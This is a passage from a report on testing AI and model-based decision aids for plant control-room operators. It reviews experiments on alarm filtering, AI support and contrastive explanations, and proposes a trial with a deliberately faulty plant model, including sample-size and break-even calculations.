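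The closest experiment to a test of bad predictions is an earlier one in Goillau's thesis. Students used an aid that let them look ahead as they scheduled steel ingots through soaking pits, the furnaces that heat ingots evenly before rolling. When he made the aid's information somewhat uncertain, their schedules got worse. When he made it even more uncertain, the schedules improved again, because the students stopped using the aid as he had intended. Moderately unreliable information seems to have done more harm than information bad enough to put people off. This could also be true of plant models, but the participants were students doing a scheduling task, and the uncertainty was in the information they received, not in equations that misrepresented a process.

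### An AI aid in a simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a much more realistic setting in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, with an average age of 25, to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the rest were staff who knew the process. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and gave each successive group more support.

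| Group | Less important alarms filtered out | Procedures on screen | AI decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three test scenarios were takeovers of a sort, since each began with a fault that the operator had to manage by hand. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start, so the operator had to hold back the pump to keep the pressure up. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor while alarms flooded the screen. The operator couldn't repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor running safely for the 18 minutes a colleague in the field needed to fix the cooling.

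Comparing group 4 with group 3 isolates the effect of the AI aid as a whole, because the groups were otherwise the same. Isolating the effect of what-if queries would require two versions of the aid that differed only in whether the operator could ask, for instance, how far the tank pressure would fall before the backup nitrogen arrived. Comparing group 4 with group 1 would be even less informative, because alarm filtering and on-screen procedures could also account for any difference.

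Amazu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether records that a plant already keeps, such as response times and the number of alarms an operator silences, can predict who will recover from a fault. Those records would also be useful in a trial of a what-if tool, because they show what operators did without the need for an eye tracker or an electrode cap.

But some of the scoring would need to change. The researchers measured accuracy by how close the operator's setting was to the range in the written procedure, so an operator who used a what-if tool to find a better setting outside that range would lose points. They also graded performance by recovery time relative to the other participants, with the fastest quarter rated "optimal", the next quarter "good" and everyone else "poor". Because about half of the participants are rated "poor" however well they do, the grades can be used to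 compare groups but not to judge whether a group was good enough to run a plant. Their five-step scale of consequences, from a safe outcome to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor, is a better measure for this purpose.

### Explanations that compare two moves

Experiments on contrastive explanations have used other participants and tasks. Van der Waa and colleagues developed a method that reports how the consequences of the controller's policy differ from those of the user's alternative. They surveyed 82 people about which explanations they preferred, and respondents tended to favour explanations of the whole policy over explanations of a single action. This is useful for deciding what to build, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, and the findings on both the planners and the Warren Spring operators are reasons to be careful about relying on preferences.

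*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive explanations, which describe how a policy differs from one the reader already knows, with complete descriptions of the same policy. The complete description generally worked better when it was no longer than the contrastive one, and no worse when it was longer. Leaving out what the two policies shared gave readers no advantage, and they had to make an effort to keep the other policy in mind while reading.

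This counts against the idea that a contrastive answer is always easier to use. It may apply less when operators ask their own questions about the tank, because someone who has just asked about holding the pumps at 1,000 m³/h already knows what the alternative is. The answer is likely to take more effort to use if the tool has picked the alternative.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) tested something closer to a pair of rollouts. They showed people videos of what followed from the software's chosen action and from an alternative. They also tested a method that splits the expected reward into its parts. Participants had to work out which outcomes the software's reward favoured, and they did significantly better when they had both kinds of explanation. For the tank, this would mean showing the two level curves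 alongside the €40 saving on electricity and the €6 penalty for a high level. The tool can easily produce both the curves and the figures once it has run the comparison.

The experiment tested whether people understood the software, but it didn't test whether they could detect an error in its model. An operator who understands the controller's objectives may still not know when to overrule it.

The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from the software that recommends physical exercises. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people. Those who saw an explanation contrasting the software's choice with the one they would probably have made became better at deciding on their own than those who saw an ordinary, one-sided explanation. Their decisions with the software's help were no less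 accurate. A similar effect would be valuable in a control room, where an operator who takes over has to manage without the controller. But choosing an exercise involves no moving process, alarms or other operators, and people can take their time.

### A trial with a faulty model

None of these experiments gave experienced operators a what-if tool and then secretly made its plant model wrong. A trial that does this is still needed, and it should compare operators with no tool, operators whose tool has a sound model, and operators whose tool has a faulty one. Without the third group, the trial would measure the tool's benefit when its model is sound but miss the harm when the model is faulty.

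The simulated plant has to be separate from the tool's model, because otherwise the trial would have no faulty condition. In the tank example, the researchers could reuse the stuck inflow meter, so that the tool approves the two-hour cut but the simulated tank then passes its limit.

The tool shouldn't always err in the same direction, or participants will learn to do the opposite of what it suggests. In some cases it should reject a good move, as the straight-line reactor model rejected 92 °C. In others, the model should be faulty but still lead to the right choice. Some cases should also pair a sound model with a situation where the operator's first instinct is wrong, because otherwise participants could score well by ignoring the tool.

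Ideally, each operator would work in all three conditions without knowing whether the model was sound. The order should vary between operators, since someone who has just seen the tool make a mistake may distrust it for the rest of the day. The researchers should record the move, the time it took and the worst consequence, and ask how confident the operator is before revealing the outcome. They could then check whether the tool helps operators make the right move more often or only makes them more confident.

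Researchers have recruited licensed operators for experiments, though doing so is hard. Operators of MIT's research reactor tried predictive graphics in the 1980s. Later, researchers working on displays for a boiling-water reactor tested six licensed crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, in a simulator of the full control room. Because few crews would be available for a what-if trial, each would have to work through many cases.

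The sample size an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. In an invented example, operators choose the right move in 70% of cases without a tool, 85% with a tool whose model is sound, and 45% with a tool whose model is faulty.

| Condition | Right moves (invented) | Change from no tool |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70% | |
| Tool with a sound model | 85% | +15 points |
| Tool with a faulty model | 45% | −25 points |

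The trial would need about 118 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gain by the usual statistical standard, and about 58 to have the same chance of detecting the 25-point loss. Twenty-four operators making five decisions each per condition would supply 120, but this is only a rough guide because decisions by the same person aren't independent. A trial with one decision from each of 23 people per group would reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 points or more.

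The same figures show how often the model can be wrong before the tool does more harm than good. If p is the share of cases in which the model is faulty, the gains and losses balance when

15 × (1 − p) = 25 × p

which gives p = 15/40, or 37.5%. On these numbers a plant could tolerate a rather poor model. But this counts every wrong move as equally bad. If the errors caused by a faulty model cost ten times as much as the errors that a sound model prevents, the right-hand side becomes 250 × p, and the break-even point falls to 15/265, or about 5.7%.

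The factor of ten applies only if the two kinds of error differ in how much harm they do. At the tank, a sound tool might mostly save a few euros of electricity while a faulty one lets the tank overflow, so a large factor would be reasonable. If the sound tool prevented overflows as often as the faulty one caused them, both sides of the equation would grow and the answer would return to 37.5%.

A fourth group could use the faulty model with a required backcast. Suppose the check catches enough errors to reduce the loss from 25 points to 10, but takes time and lowers the gain from a sound model to 12. With the factor of ten, the tool would break even when the model is faulty in 12/112, or 10.7%, of cases, nearly twice the previous threshold. To use any of these thresholds, a plant would have to estimate p from its own records by counting the cases in which the model was wrong enough to change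 the best move.
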